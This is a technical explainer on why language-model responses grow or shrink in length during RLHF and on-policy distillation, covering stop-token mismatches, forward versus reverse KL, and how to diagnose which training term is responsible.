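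| `pad_token_id` | the stop token's | Supplies padding for models without a padding token |
| `max_new_tokens` | 32 in the example | Caps the response |
| `stop_token` | `eos` | Ends the response at the model's stop token |
| `missing_eos_penalty` | 1.0 in the example | Lowers the score of unfinished responses |

A 32-token cap suits only very short responses. The library's current documentation lists the PPO trainer as experimental, so setting names may change between versions.

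The list of generation settings omits temperature, which should be 1 unless the code applies the same temperature when it computes the log-ratios. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler sharpens the policy's distribution, so a policy that gives two words probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 draws them 80% and 20% of the time. If the reference gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the average log-ratio is −0.04, so the policy again earns a bonus for writing what the reference would have written.

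### Distillation between models with different stop tokens

On-policy distillation trains a student model on the KL reward alone, with β = 1 and a teacher model as the reference. It uses no reward model, so changes in response length can't come from reward-model bias toward long answers.

Even so, responses often become much longer. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes abrupt growth in response length, after which responses cut off at the length cap dominate the training data and accuracy falls sharply. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports that responses grew sharply longer, with more truncation and repetition, during training of the model Intern-S2-Preview, although its task scores improved modestly. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, length grew rapidly and task performance fell.

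*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this growth to a mismatch between stop tokens. (A different group wrote the 2023 paper on token-level guidance.) A base model learns to end a document with an end-of-text token. Further training teaches a chat model to end its reply with a different token, such as an end-of-message token. Both tokens do the same job, but the per-token reward treats them as unrelated choices.

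In the main experiment, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was the post-trained Qwen3-4B, with its extended thinking mode switched off. The student trained on competition mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 64 responses per step and a cap of 7,168 tokens. Each token got credit only for its own reward.

Early in training, the student gave its end-of-text token a probability of about 0.8 at the end of a response. The teacher gave more probability to the end-of-message token, which had a probability of only about 10⁻¹¹ under the student. Whenever the student stopped with the end-of-text token, the reward was negative and the update made stopping less likely. The probability of that token fell to nearly zero, and a large share of responses reached the length cap.

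The student had almost no chance to learn the teacher's token instead. The run covered at most 92 million token positions. If the student had given the end-of-message token a probability of 10⁻¹¹ at each position, it would have sampled that token about 0.001 times in expectation.

The long responses contained little extra reasoning. In one test, the student reached the correct answer after 1,094 tokens and then wrote 7,098 more, including 704 repetitions of a final-answer block. In another, it reached the correct answer after 462 tokens and then wrote 7,730 more.

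Such text can also make accuracy appear to fall, because one standard grader reads only the last 300 characters of a response and can miss a correct answer that comes earlier. When Yang and colleagues instead used a grader that looked for a boxed answer, accuracy gains could persist even when responses grew far longer.

### Four ways to align the stop tokens

Yang and colleagues compared four corrections. The table adds an invented example in which the teacher assigns a probability of 0.95 to the end-of-message token and 0.001 to the end-of-text token, while the student assigns 0.8 to the end-of-text token. The reward shown is for the student stopping with the end-of-text token.

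| Correction | What it changes | Reward for stopping | Effect on length in the Qwen3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | −6.7 | Grew towards the cap |
| Shared decoding set | Either token ends the response | −6.7 | Almost the same as no correction |
| Teacher-side mapping | Moves the teacher's total stop probability onto the student's token | +0.17 | Much closer to the teacher's |
| Shared stop class | Adds up the stop tokens' probabilities in both models | +0.17 | Much closer to the teacher's |
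| Single stop token | Maps the teacher's probability and removes the student's other stop tokens | +0.17 | Much closer to the teacher's |

Changing only the decoder fails because the student almost never samples the teacher's token and the reward for its own token stays negative. The other three corrections change the reward, and their runs behaved similarly. Yang and colleagues report training curves but no table of final lengths. The curves distinguish the decoder fix from the three successful methods but aren't enough to rank those three.

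They recommend teacher-side mapping as the simplest fix for this pair of models, and the shared stop class as a general default. The shared class doesn't require the developer to pick a preferred token, but it assumes that every token in the class ends the response. In a conversation with tools, one special token may end a message while another hands control to a tool, and merging them could disrupt the exchange.

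*SimpleOPD* masks special tokens and adds a KL loss towards the student's own reference model. Masking removes the negative reward for stopping, but it also removes the teacher's guidance about when to stop. The added KL loss can replace some of that guidance if the reference model stops at sensible points.

To detect a stop-token mismatch, a developer has to compare the probabilities that the two models give each stop token at the ends of responses, because their configuration files may not reveal it. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The configuration files of the base and post-trained Gemma models list the same two stop tokens, but the base model mostly uses one and the post-trained model gives much higher probability to the other. Without a correction, stop probability fell to near zero in both families. The shared stop class shortened responses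 substantially in both, though Llama's remained clearly longer than its teacher's.

Ordinary RLHF usually avoids this problem because the policy starts as a copy of its reference. The problem can reappear if the developer uses a reference from an earlier stage of training.

### Growth that remains after the correction

Responses still grew early in training with the shared stop class, before shortening again. Yang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the immediate-only credit described earlier. At any position, immediate-only updates omit the later part of the KL gradient, including an upward push on the stop token's logit equal to

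p × C,

where p is the student's stop probability and C is the expected KL still to come after the next token.

In the earlier stopping decision, p was 0.1 and continuing added 2 nats, so C is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the missing push is 0.18 at β = 1. As the student comes to resemble the teacher, C and the missing push both shrink. This would fit growth followed by recovery, but none of their runs restores the later terms, so the explanation is untested.

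The formula also implies that restoring those terms would do little once the probability of stopping, p, has fallen close to zero. If p is one in a million and the rest of the response would add 100 nats of divergence, the push is only 0.0001.

A second experiment used the final K2-Horizon-7B model as the teacher and checkpoints from earlier training stages as the students. The pretraining checkpoint already gave the teacher's stop token a noticeable probability, so ordinary distillation shifted the student to that token without any correction. Later in the 400-step run, the probabilities of both stop tokens fell and nearly all responses reached the length cap. This also happened with the shared stop class, though more gradually, so mismatched stop tokens can't be the whole cause.

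Students from the later stages showed no such collapse, with or without the correction, but their runs lasted only 200 steps, so a collapse later in training is still possible.

Luo and colleagues blame an interaction between the student's own text and a training objective that implicitly favours long, repetitive responses. This may happen because, once the student starts repeating itself, the teacher also predicts more repetition and gives stopping a low probability, so the reward at each token favours continuing. In runs that average the loss over all tokens in a batch, the longest responses also contribute the most terms. Their method, Stable-OPD, adds a divergence constraint towards a reference model and mixes responses from different sources. It prevented the collapse and improved performance by 7.2% on average across several mathematics datasets.

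The training prompt can also affect response length. Yang and colleagues found that training with a prompt that asks for a last line beginning "Answer:" led to shorter responses than training with one that asks for a boxed answer. The difference persisted when they tested both models with the same prompt, so a comparison of KL settings should keep the training prompt fixed.

### Forward KL and length growth in CRISP

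The distillation reward above corresponds to the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ teacher), and the forward KL is KL(teacher ‖ π). Both are zero when the student and teacher distributions agree, so a student that could match its teacher exactly at every position would stop equally often under either. In practice, two sets of experiments found opposite effects on length.

*CRISP* (2026) trains a model to reason more briefly by using it as its own teacher. Only the teacher's prompt includes an instruction to be concise. Every 50 steps, the training code copies the student's weights to the teacher. The loss uses the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of the student's text.

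These results are for Qwen3-8B after 99 steps, with a test cap of 30,000 tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and compares each distribution with the average of the two.

| Training | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,884 | 95.7% | 14,229 | 76.2% |
| Reverse KL | 3,339 | 95.7% | 11,799 | 75.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3,281 | 94.8% | 11,856 | 71.7% |
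| Forward KL | 29,135 | 5.7% | 30,000 | 0.4% |

Responses get shorter under reverse KL because the student learns to choose the tokens that a version of itself instructed to be concise would choose. The student has no incentive to avoid later penalties, because differentiating the loss at each position gives a token no credit for avoiding them. The same instruction at test time, without training, shortened MATH-500 responses to 3,833 tokens.

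*CRISP* attributes the failure of forward KL to updates that are weighted by the teacher's probabilities regardless of what the student currently does. It argues that when the teacher is an old copy of the student, these updates keep pushing probability into text the student never generates. This explanation is incomplete, because the gradient of forward KL with respect to a token's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so the update shrinks as the student approaches the teacher. The teacher had also changed only once by step 99, which left little time for errors to compound over successive copies.

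A rapidly changing teacher can also hurt training under reverse KL. When the code updated the teacher after every step, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 60.8% and responses grew longer than the original model's. With a teacher that stayed fixed for all 99 steps, MATH-500 accuracy was 95.1% and responses were 18% shorter.

### Reverse KL and length growth with a larger teacher

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, distilled the post-trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-0.6B-Base. (This is a different group from the one that studied decisions to retry a problem.) They varied the KL direction, the length of the training text, and whether the student or the teacher wrote it. The table gives average response lengths on MATH500, where responses were capped at 8,192 tokens.

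| Training text | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens, by student | Qwen3-4B | 3,876 | 2,482 |
| 128 tokens, by student | Qwen3-8B | 3,783 | 2,364 |
| 128 tokens, by teacher | Qwen3-4B | 2,727 | 2,140 |
| 128 tokens, by teacher | Qwen3-8B | 2,171 | 2,266 |
| 4,096 tokens, by student | Qwen3-4B | 2,031 | 8,189 |
| 4,096 tokens, by student | Qwen3-8B | 6,134 | 8,191 |
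| 4,096 tokens, by teacher | Qwen3-4B | 6,257 | 7,951 |
| 4,096 tokens, by teacher | Qwen3-8B | 1,962 | 7,669 |

With long training text, reverse KL produced responses close to the length cap in every case. Forward KL gave shorter responses, but two of its four averages still exceeded 6,000 tokens. With short training text, reverse KL usually gave shorter responses than forward KL.

Zhao and colleagues connect the growth in length to entropy, which fell almost to zero under reverse KL with long training text. They then mixed forward and reverse KL, using 4,096 tokens of student text and the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Length still grew when the two had equal weights. Giving forward KL most of the weight kept length stable and preserved most of the accuracy of pure reverse KL.

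They also found a remedy that keeps reverse KL. Training started with short text and moved to longer text only while entropy stayed above a threshold. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, average length over four benchmarks fell from 8,185 to 2,688 tokens, and average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 40.0%.

### Why the two sets of results may differ

A stop-token mismatch could explain much of the contrast. Zhao and colleagues paired a Qwen3 base student with post-trained Qwen3 teachers, the same kind of pairing in which Yang and colleagues found the mismatch. In *CRISP*, the student and teacher are copies of one model, so they start with the same stopping behavior.

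Forward and reverse KL produce very different gradients when the student gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives a stop token probability 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, with the other tokens in the same proportions in both models. Forward KL pushes the stop token's logit up with a gradient of 0.899, the difference between the two probabilities. Reverse KL also pushes it up, but its gradient is scaled by the student's probability and is only about 0.009. At a student probability of 10⁻¹¹, the reverse KL gradient is almost zero, even though the loss covers the whole vocabulary. Yang and colleagues make the same point about full-vocabulary reverse KL, though they didn't test it because of the computation it requires.

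If the student and teacher use different stop tokens, reverse KL would therefore suppress the student's stop token without teaching it the teacher's, while forward KL could teach it the teacher's. This would fit the results with 128-token training text, which rarely reaches the end of a solution and so gives reverse KL few chances to suppress stopping. It would also explain why reverse KL led to long responses even when the teacher wrote the training text, since the student's own repetition couldn't have fed back into training in that case. But low entropy could produce some of the same pattern, and the mismatch doesn't explain why response length under forward KL varied so much between teachers.

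The mismatch also can't explain the collapse under forward KL in *CRISP*. Forward KL may make the student spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, including unlikely tokens that can derail reasoning thousands of tokens long. Or the teacher's extra instruction may create differences the student can't reproduce from its own prompt. Testing forward KL with a fixed teacher, and then with the same prompt for both models, would help separate these explanations from the effect of updating the teacher.

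Forward KL can work even when the teacher is a changing copy of the student. In *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a moving average of the policy's past weights as the teacher. They applied forward KL only to problems the policy had already solved and ordinary reinforcement learning to the rest. They measured excess length on easy problems relative to the shortest average response length among checkpoints that were accurate enough on those problems. Forward KL reduced this excess from 19.0% to −3.7%, and average accuracy matched or exceeded that of reinforcement learning alone.

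Their teacher changes gradually and has no added instruction to be concise. At every position, the loss covers only the teacher's most likely tokens and the stop tokens, so the student always gets a signal about stopping. Any of these differences from *CRISP* could explain the stability, as could the restriction to solved problems.

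## Finding out which term is changing response length

When responses grow or shrink during training, the cause may be the reward model, the KL penalty, an entropy bonus, the way the loss weights tokens or a fault in sampling, and several of these can act at once. The first check is to log each term separately, which needs no extra training. The next is to measure how strongly each term rewards length among several responses to the same prompt. Training again with one term changed takes the most compute, so it comes last.

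### Log the terms separately

A run should record the reward model's score, the summed KL, the mean KL per token, the entropy per token, the share of responses that reach the length cap, and the log-ratio of the stop token at each position.

Standard dashboards show only some of these quantities. Hugging Face's PPO trainer logs the score and the summed KL separately, but its `objective/entropy` sums −log π over the tokens of a response. If responses grow from 100 to 200 tokens at 0.5 nats per token, this metric doubles even though the policy is no less certain. `policy/entropy_avg` is an average, so it doesn't have this problem. The documentation also advises checking that `objective/rlhf_reward`, the score after the KL penalty, keeps rising, but it also rises when a run exploits a length-biased reward model.

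The policy and the reference model both compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so the code can record the stop token's log-ratio even where the policy wrote a different token. In their stop-token study, Yang and colleagues recorded stop probabilities at the last position of each response. That was enough to detect a collapse, but last positions overstate how likely the policy is to stop in general, because a finished response ends where the policy sampled the stop token. Recording the log-ratio at every sentence end where the reference gives the stop token a probability of at least 1% avoids this selection bias.

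Even the length curve can be misleading. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tried a method that samples 16 responses per prompt and trains only on the shortest eight. Early in training, responses seemed shorter than the baseline's only because the code measured length after discarding the longer half. They later grew longer than the baseline's.

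The total loss is also a poor guide. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PPO training on four olympiad problems in which the loss fell as responses grew, and presents this as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. But when the reward is negative and the code averages the loss over tokens, a longer response has a smaller loss by arithmetic alone, so the correlation doesn't show which change caused the other.

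Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends checking entropy, length and the standard deviation of the reward together when entropy collapses and then explodes. The standard deviation matters for length too, because GRPO divides the centered rewards by it.

The table lists the pattern to expect from each cause.

| Cause | Pattern in the logs | What else could produce it | Basis |
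|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model prefers length | Score and length rise together; the stop token's log-ratio turns negative at natural endings | Longer answers are better | First part measured, second part theory |
| KL penalty in the reward | Responses shorten after the policy has left the reference; the stop token's log-ratio turns positive | Reward model prefers short answers | Theory |
| Entropy bonus in the reward | Length and summed entropy rise while the score stays flat | An uncertain policy that writes more anyway | Theory |
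| Sampling fault | The average summed KL stays below zero | Responses from an outdated copy of the policy | Theory and library guidance |
| Mismatched stop tokens | Stop probability falls to near zero; most responses reach the cap | Repetition | Measured by Yang and colleagues |
| Loss divided by response length | Wrong answers grow longer than right ones | Hard problems need longer attempts | Partly measured by Nohara and colleagues |

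The entropy pattern is the weakest of these signs. *PEAR* (2025) found that average entropy and response length correlate positively in every family of reasoning models it examined, so the two can rise together without an entropy bonus.

Responses can also shrink for reasons other than the KL penalty. Nohara and colleagues trained without one. When they generated answers to 512 prompts at a time and updated the model on 32 at a time, responses shortened and validation scores fell. When both numbers were 64, responses grew steadily. The gap between the token probabilities computed by the sampling software and by the training software was much larger in the 512/32 run, so that gap is worth logging before changing β.

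In GRPO, prompts where every sampled answer is correct also provide a partial control within the run. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracks response length on these prompts. If the reward has no KL or entropy term, their advantages are all zero, so any change in length must come from terms in the loss or from updates on other prompts. The auditor should choose the prompts at the start and keep the set fixed, because the policy starts to answer harder prompts correctly every time as it improves.

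### Measure the push on length within each prompt

When the KL and entropy terms are in the reward, the return of a response is its score minus the KL penalty plus the entropy bonus. Covariances add up in the same way, so among the responses to one prompt

Cov(length, return) = Cov(length, score) − β Cov(length, KL sum) + α Cov(length, entropy sum).

If the total is positive, the update favours longer responses. The three parts show how much each term contributes. The sum excludes any KL penalty or entropy bonus applied in the loss rather than as a reward. As with the slope of score against length, the calculation has to compare responses to the same prompt.

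Here are six invented responses to one prompt. β is 0.05, the KL term is in the reward, there is no entropy bonus, and the length cap is 400 tokens. Each response's advantage is its return minus the group mean of 0.50, divided by the group standard deviation of 0.20.

| Length | Score | KL sum | KL penalty | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| 140 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.50 |
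| 180 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| 220 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | +1.00 |
| 260 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.75 | +1.25 |

The covariance of length with the score is 15.7, and the KL penalty subtracts 7.3, leaving 8.3 (the figures are rounded). Dividing these by the variance of length, 4,667, shows that each extra token is associated with 0.0034 more score and 0.0016 more penalty, a net gain of 0.0018. The KL sums are positive and no response reached the cap, so there is no sign of a sampling fault. The score will tend to make responses longer, and the KL penalty roughly halves that effect.

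An entropy bonus in the reward would change this conclusion. With α at 0.01 and 0.5 nats of entropy per token, the bonus would add 0.005 to the reward for each extra token, which is more than the score adds.

Editing responses, as Kim and colleagues did, can separate the reward model's length bias from the value of fuller content. If the developer cuts the 300-token response to 180 tokens while keeping its content, and its score falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the score drops by 0.0025 per token removed. That is about three quarters of the slope of 0.0034, so most of the push toward longer responses in this example comes from the reward model's length bias. A β of about 0.107 would cancel the push on this batch, but correcting the reward model is better. A real diagnosis should average over hundreds of prompts and many edited responses, because a covariance estimated from six samples is very noisy.

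At the Gibbs optimum, all responses to a prompt have the same return, so the total covariance between return and length is zero even if a biased reward model has already doubled the length. The bias is still visible in the separate parts, where a large positive score part is cancelled by a KL part of the same size. Recording both parts from the first training steps also shows which one changed first.

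This decomposition is simple algebra, but I don't know of any published training run where anyone checked how well it predicts changes in length. A real network shares parameters across responses, so the prediction can only be approximate.

### The length mass in GRPO

*Cliff* analyses the same push for GRPO, where every token in a response has the same advantage A. Each ordinary token counts as +A towards lengthening and the stop token as −A, so a finished response of T tokens contributes (T − 2)A. The advantages in a group sum to zero, which removes the −2A terms. The paper calls what remains the length mass:

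Φ = sum of A × T over the group.

This is the covariance of length with the advantage, multiplied by the number of responses. For the six responses above it is 250, made up of 470 from the score and −220 from the KL penalty.

When a checker scores answers as right or wrong, the formula becomes

Φ = N σ (average length of right answers − average length of wrong answers),

where N is the number of responses and σ is the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose a checker accepts the responses with 140, 220 and 300 tokens. Right answers then average 220 tokens and wrong ones 180, σ is 0.5, and Φ is 6 × 0.5 × 40 = 120. GRPO should therefore lengthen responses when right answers are longer than wrong ones, and shorten them when they are shorter.

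*Cliff* concludes that a policy can't exploit length under GRPO, because lengthening helps only if longer responses are more often correct. This holds when a reliable checker assigns the reward. But a learned reward model may score longer responses higher, which makes Φ positive even if the extra text is worthless.

The derivation assumes one centred advantage per response, a stop token at the end of each response, and a loss that weights all tokens equally. It also treats every ordinary token as equally relevant to length, which is a rough approximation. In the middle of a word, the stop token has almost no probability, so making the next token more likely barely affects stopping.

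A more exact version follows from the gradient for the stop token's logit, which Yang and colleagues also use. At a position with stop probability p, sampling the stop token pushes its logit up by A(1 − p), and sampling any other token pushes it down by Ap. Summing these over a centred group replaces T in the length mass with the sum of the stop probabilities along each response. A response that passes three places with a 30% chance of stopping and ends at one with a 90% chance has a sum of 1.8. A response twice as long that also ends at one with a 90% chance, but passes no 30% places, has a sum of 0.9, so it counts half as much.

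*Cliff* derives the length mass but doesn't measure it, and its runs used no KL penalty. It does offer an indirect test. Its method can give positive credit to the correct beginning of a wrong answer, which should lengthen responses, according to the extended formula. Responses averaged 1,506 tokens with no credit, 1,481 with half credit, and 1,959 with full credit, so length didn't rise steadily with credit.

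Nohara and colleagues tracked the difference in length between right and wrong answers, divided by the overall mean length. It became strongly negative when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the original GRPO loss. Under the length-mass formula, that should shorten responses. But the original loss divides by response length, which breaks the equal-weight assumption. They interpret the result as a failure to suppress long wrong answers.

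*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that with this division, responses get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low. It describes the effect as modest in GRPO, where right and wrong answers contribute about equally, and stronger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers a way to check this by comparing a simpler fine-tuning method trained on right responses alone with the same method trained on both right and wrong ones. Training on both produced longer outputs.

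### Run controls with one term changed

If the cause is still unclear from the logs and covariances, the developer can replace the score with a constant and train again. The expected return is then a constant minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference, so it is highest only when the policy equals the reference.

| Control run | What length should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Constant score, KL in the reward, starting from the reference | Stay where it is | Theory |
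| The same, starting from the checkpoint whose length has drifted | Return to the reference's, perhaps after falling below it | Theory |
| Real score, KL moved from the reward to the loss | Rise if the penalty on later tokens was holding it down | Theory; published comparisons don't isolate it |
| Real score, no entropy bonus | Fall if the bonus was lengthening responses | Partly tested, with the bonus in the loss |

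If length drifts steadily in the first run, the code contains a length incentive that doesn't come from the score. Doing that run with two constant scores, zero and the original run's average, helps find the source. Without discounting, both should give the same length, so a difference points to reward whitening, centring or a discounted score. The developer should first switch off the entropy bonus, the penalty for a missing stop token and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, then restore them one at a time.

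Random scores can't replace a constant score, because GRPO turns a constant score into zero advantages but gives random scores advantages of the usual size. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on prompts that combined a mathematics instruction with meaningless tokens. Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. They didn't report response length, but a reward that can change accuracy this much isn't a neutral baseline.

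Their results are also a reason to repeat each control with several random seeds. In another experiment, 16 runs started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 4.5 points, but one ended at 80.0%.

The published experiment closest to the constant-score control is Yang and colleagues' distillation on the KL signal alone, though the student starts far from the teacher and each token gets credit only for its own KL term. Their method of changing one part at a time also suits RLHF. When they applied their stop-token correction to students that already used the teacher's stop token, length barely changed. A developer can test any fix the same way, by applying it to a run that doesn't have the fault.

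The developer should move the KL term from the reward to the loss by replacing k1 with k2, which removes only the credit for later penalties. The developer should apply the penalty after GRPO's normalisation in both runs, so that β means the same in each.

Removing the entropy bonus changes exploration as well as the reward for longer text. If the bonus is in the reward, moving it to the loss is a better test, because this removes only the credit each token gets for the entropy of later tokens.

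The terms' effects on length may not be additive. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained a model with a reward based on token entropy, and responses grew to about 8,100 tokens while entropy over the response approached zero. Adding a KL penalty made responses collapse to short ones instead, and final accuracy did not improve. Removing a term therefore shows its effect in the presence of the others, which may differ from its effect alone.

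### Compare runs at equal KL as well as equal β

Two runs with the same β can end up at different distances from the reference, and length often changes with distance. Suppose a run with the KL term in the reward and β at 0.05 averages 200 tokens per response and a KL of 4 nats. Moving the term to the loss at the same β gives 260 tokens and 8 nats. Raising β to 0.10 brings this second run back to 4 nats, at 210 tokens. Moving the term therefore adds 60 tokens at the same β, but only 10 at the same KL.

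Comparing runs at equal β shows what will happen if a developer changes only the placement of the KL penalty. Because that change can also make the penalty weaker or stronger, a second comparison at equal KL tests whether placement affects length in any other way.

Matching the summed KL is also flawed, because the sum depends on response length. A 400-token response with the same total as a 200-token one has half the average KL per token. So developers should also compare the KL over an initial span that nearly all responses fill, such as the first 50 tokens.

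Brown and colleagues trained models with their method and with PPO at several KL coefficients, then compared the reward each method achieved at a given KL. The same approach could be used here by plotting response length instead of reward against KL. Each of their default runs took about five hours on four A100 GPUs, so such a sweep is feasible for small models.

### Length that improves the answer

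None of these steps alone is enough to determine whether extra length is worthwhile. Editing responses helps with padding, but cutting a useful check or example from a longer answer reduces both quality and length.

Accuracy on a separate test can help, but the result may depend on which test is used. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with length penalties of different strengths. On the 2024 AIME, the best penalised policy scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the policy without a penalty scored 19.5% at more than 12,000. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose with length over almost the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

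Whether longer responses help also depends on how many answers a user samples. In many of their comparisons, the accuracy of a majority vote over repeated samples rose as responses grew longer, even where the accuracy of single samples had levelled off or fallen.
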